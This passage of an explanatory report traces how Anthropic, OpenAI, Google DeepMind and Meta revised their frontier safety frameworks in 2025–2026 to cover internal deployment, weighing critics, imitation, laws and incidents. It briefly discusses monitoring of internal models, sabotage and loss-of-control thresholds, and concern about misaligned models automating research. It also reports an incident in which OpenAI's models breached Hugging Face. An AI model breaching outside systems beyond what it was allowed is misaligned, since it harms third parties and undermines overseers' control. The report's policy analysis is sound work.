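| March to May 2025 | Reports by Apollo and Forethought (April) | Anthropic promises an affirmative case (31 March); OpenAI covers internal-only agents (15 April); Anthropic narrows protection against insiders (14 May) |
| July to September 2025 | EU code of practice (July); California enacts SB 53 (September) | Google DeepMind requires approval for large-scale internal use (22 September) |
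| January to May 2026 | SB 53 takes effect (January); dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex (February) | Anthropic introduces risk reports (24 February); Google DeepMind covers high-risk internal use (17 April); OpenAI publishes the FGF (28 May) |
| July to November 2026 | OpenAI's models breach Hugging Face (July) | OpenAI extends monitoring and adds reviews before staff use, outside its framework |

#### Revisions that came first

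Before the main criticism appeared, Anthropic had set its first rules on misuse by staff and a threshold for automated research, and OpenAI had set a limit on development. The critics of 2025 were partly asking other companies to adopt measures that Anthropic already had.

Some later changes went against the critics. Google DeepMind dropped its passage on monitoring large internal deployments less than three weeks after METR published its note, though the note probably came too late to affect the text. Anthropic reduced its promised protection against insiders a month after Forethought asked for more.

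#### Direct evidence of influence

The critics also advised developers. METR's *Response to Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence* (2025), sent to the US government that March, says that METR had advised many leading developers on their frameworks. Google DeepMind thanked METR and Apollo for their input on version 2.0 of its framework. These links make it more likely that the critics influenced the revisions, but they do not show which clauses, if any, a critic suggested.

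OpenAI almost certainly knew the argument when it revised its framework. In its February 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, METR warned that evaluations before a public release "do not address risks from internal deployment", according to an excerpt on Longterm Wiki. Less than seven weeks later, OpenAI extended its framework to agents used only by staff. Apollo's and Forethought's reports came out in the same month as the revision, so they are less likely to have prompted it, unless OpenAI saw drafts.

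Google DeepMind's revision of September 2025 is the strongest evidence that the critics had influence. Sixteen months earlier, an employee had told Stein-Perlman that the machine-learning thresholds would require the company to think about internal deployment. The revision introduced reviews for those thresholds. The stated reason was the use of possibly misaligned models in AI development, which was also the critics' main concern. But the company may have reached the same conclusion through its own research.

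#### Imitation

The companies also copied one another. OpenAI acknowledged that it had learned from Anthropic. Google DeepMind's phrase "large-scale internal deployment" matches OpenAI's wording from five months earlier rather than METR's "widespread internal usage". AISafety.info's *All the labs AI safety plans* (2025) describes the three frameworks as having similar "bones".

Developers can also copy each other's weaker promises. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers objected that the leading developers had made parts of their commitments depend on what competitors do. If each company waits for the others, none may ever apply the stricter rule.

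#### Laws

The new laws explain two documents better than the criticism does. OpenAI wrote the FGF to meet its legal duties in California and the EU. Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which the Future of Life Institute lists as last updated in March 2026. That framework is similar but not identical to the RSP. Its two tiers for sabotage and loss of control cover high-stakes sabotage and automated research.

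California's SB 53 directly shaped the wording of a clause in Meta's April 2026 framework. In the clause, Meta promises to assess catastrophic risk from internal use and, as appropriate, send authorities a summary. The law requires large developers to send the state almost the same thing.

The law is a weaker explanation for the revisions of spring 2025, which came months before California enacted it. It might help explain Google DeepMind's September revision, because the company could have anticipated the bill, but that revision introduced reviews that went further than the bill's requirement to describe an approach.

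#### More capable models and incidents

Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026, after it had difficulty ruling out that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 could replace junior researchers. Critics had asked for more information about unreleased models, and the new risk reports provided it. Anthropic also dropped the safeguards that its research thresholds had required. Critics had not asked for this change, which Anthropic justified by pointing to its competitors.

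Growing model capabilities and incidents had the clearest effect on OpenAI's revisions. In its 2026 survey reply, OpenAI linked its new concern about internal use to models' stronger hacking skills, and in August it cited both the Hugging Face breach and Astra's test results as reasons to act urgently. METR had asked for better monitoring of internal models in January 2025, but OpenAI extended its monitoring to all internal use involving tools only after the breach, almost two years after METR's request.
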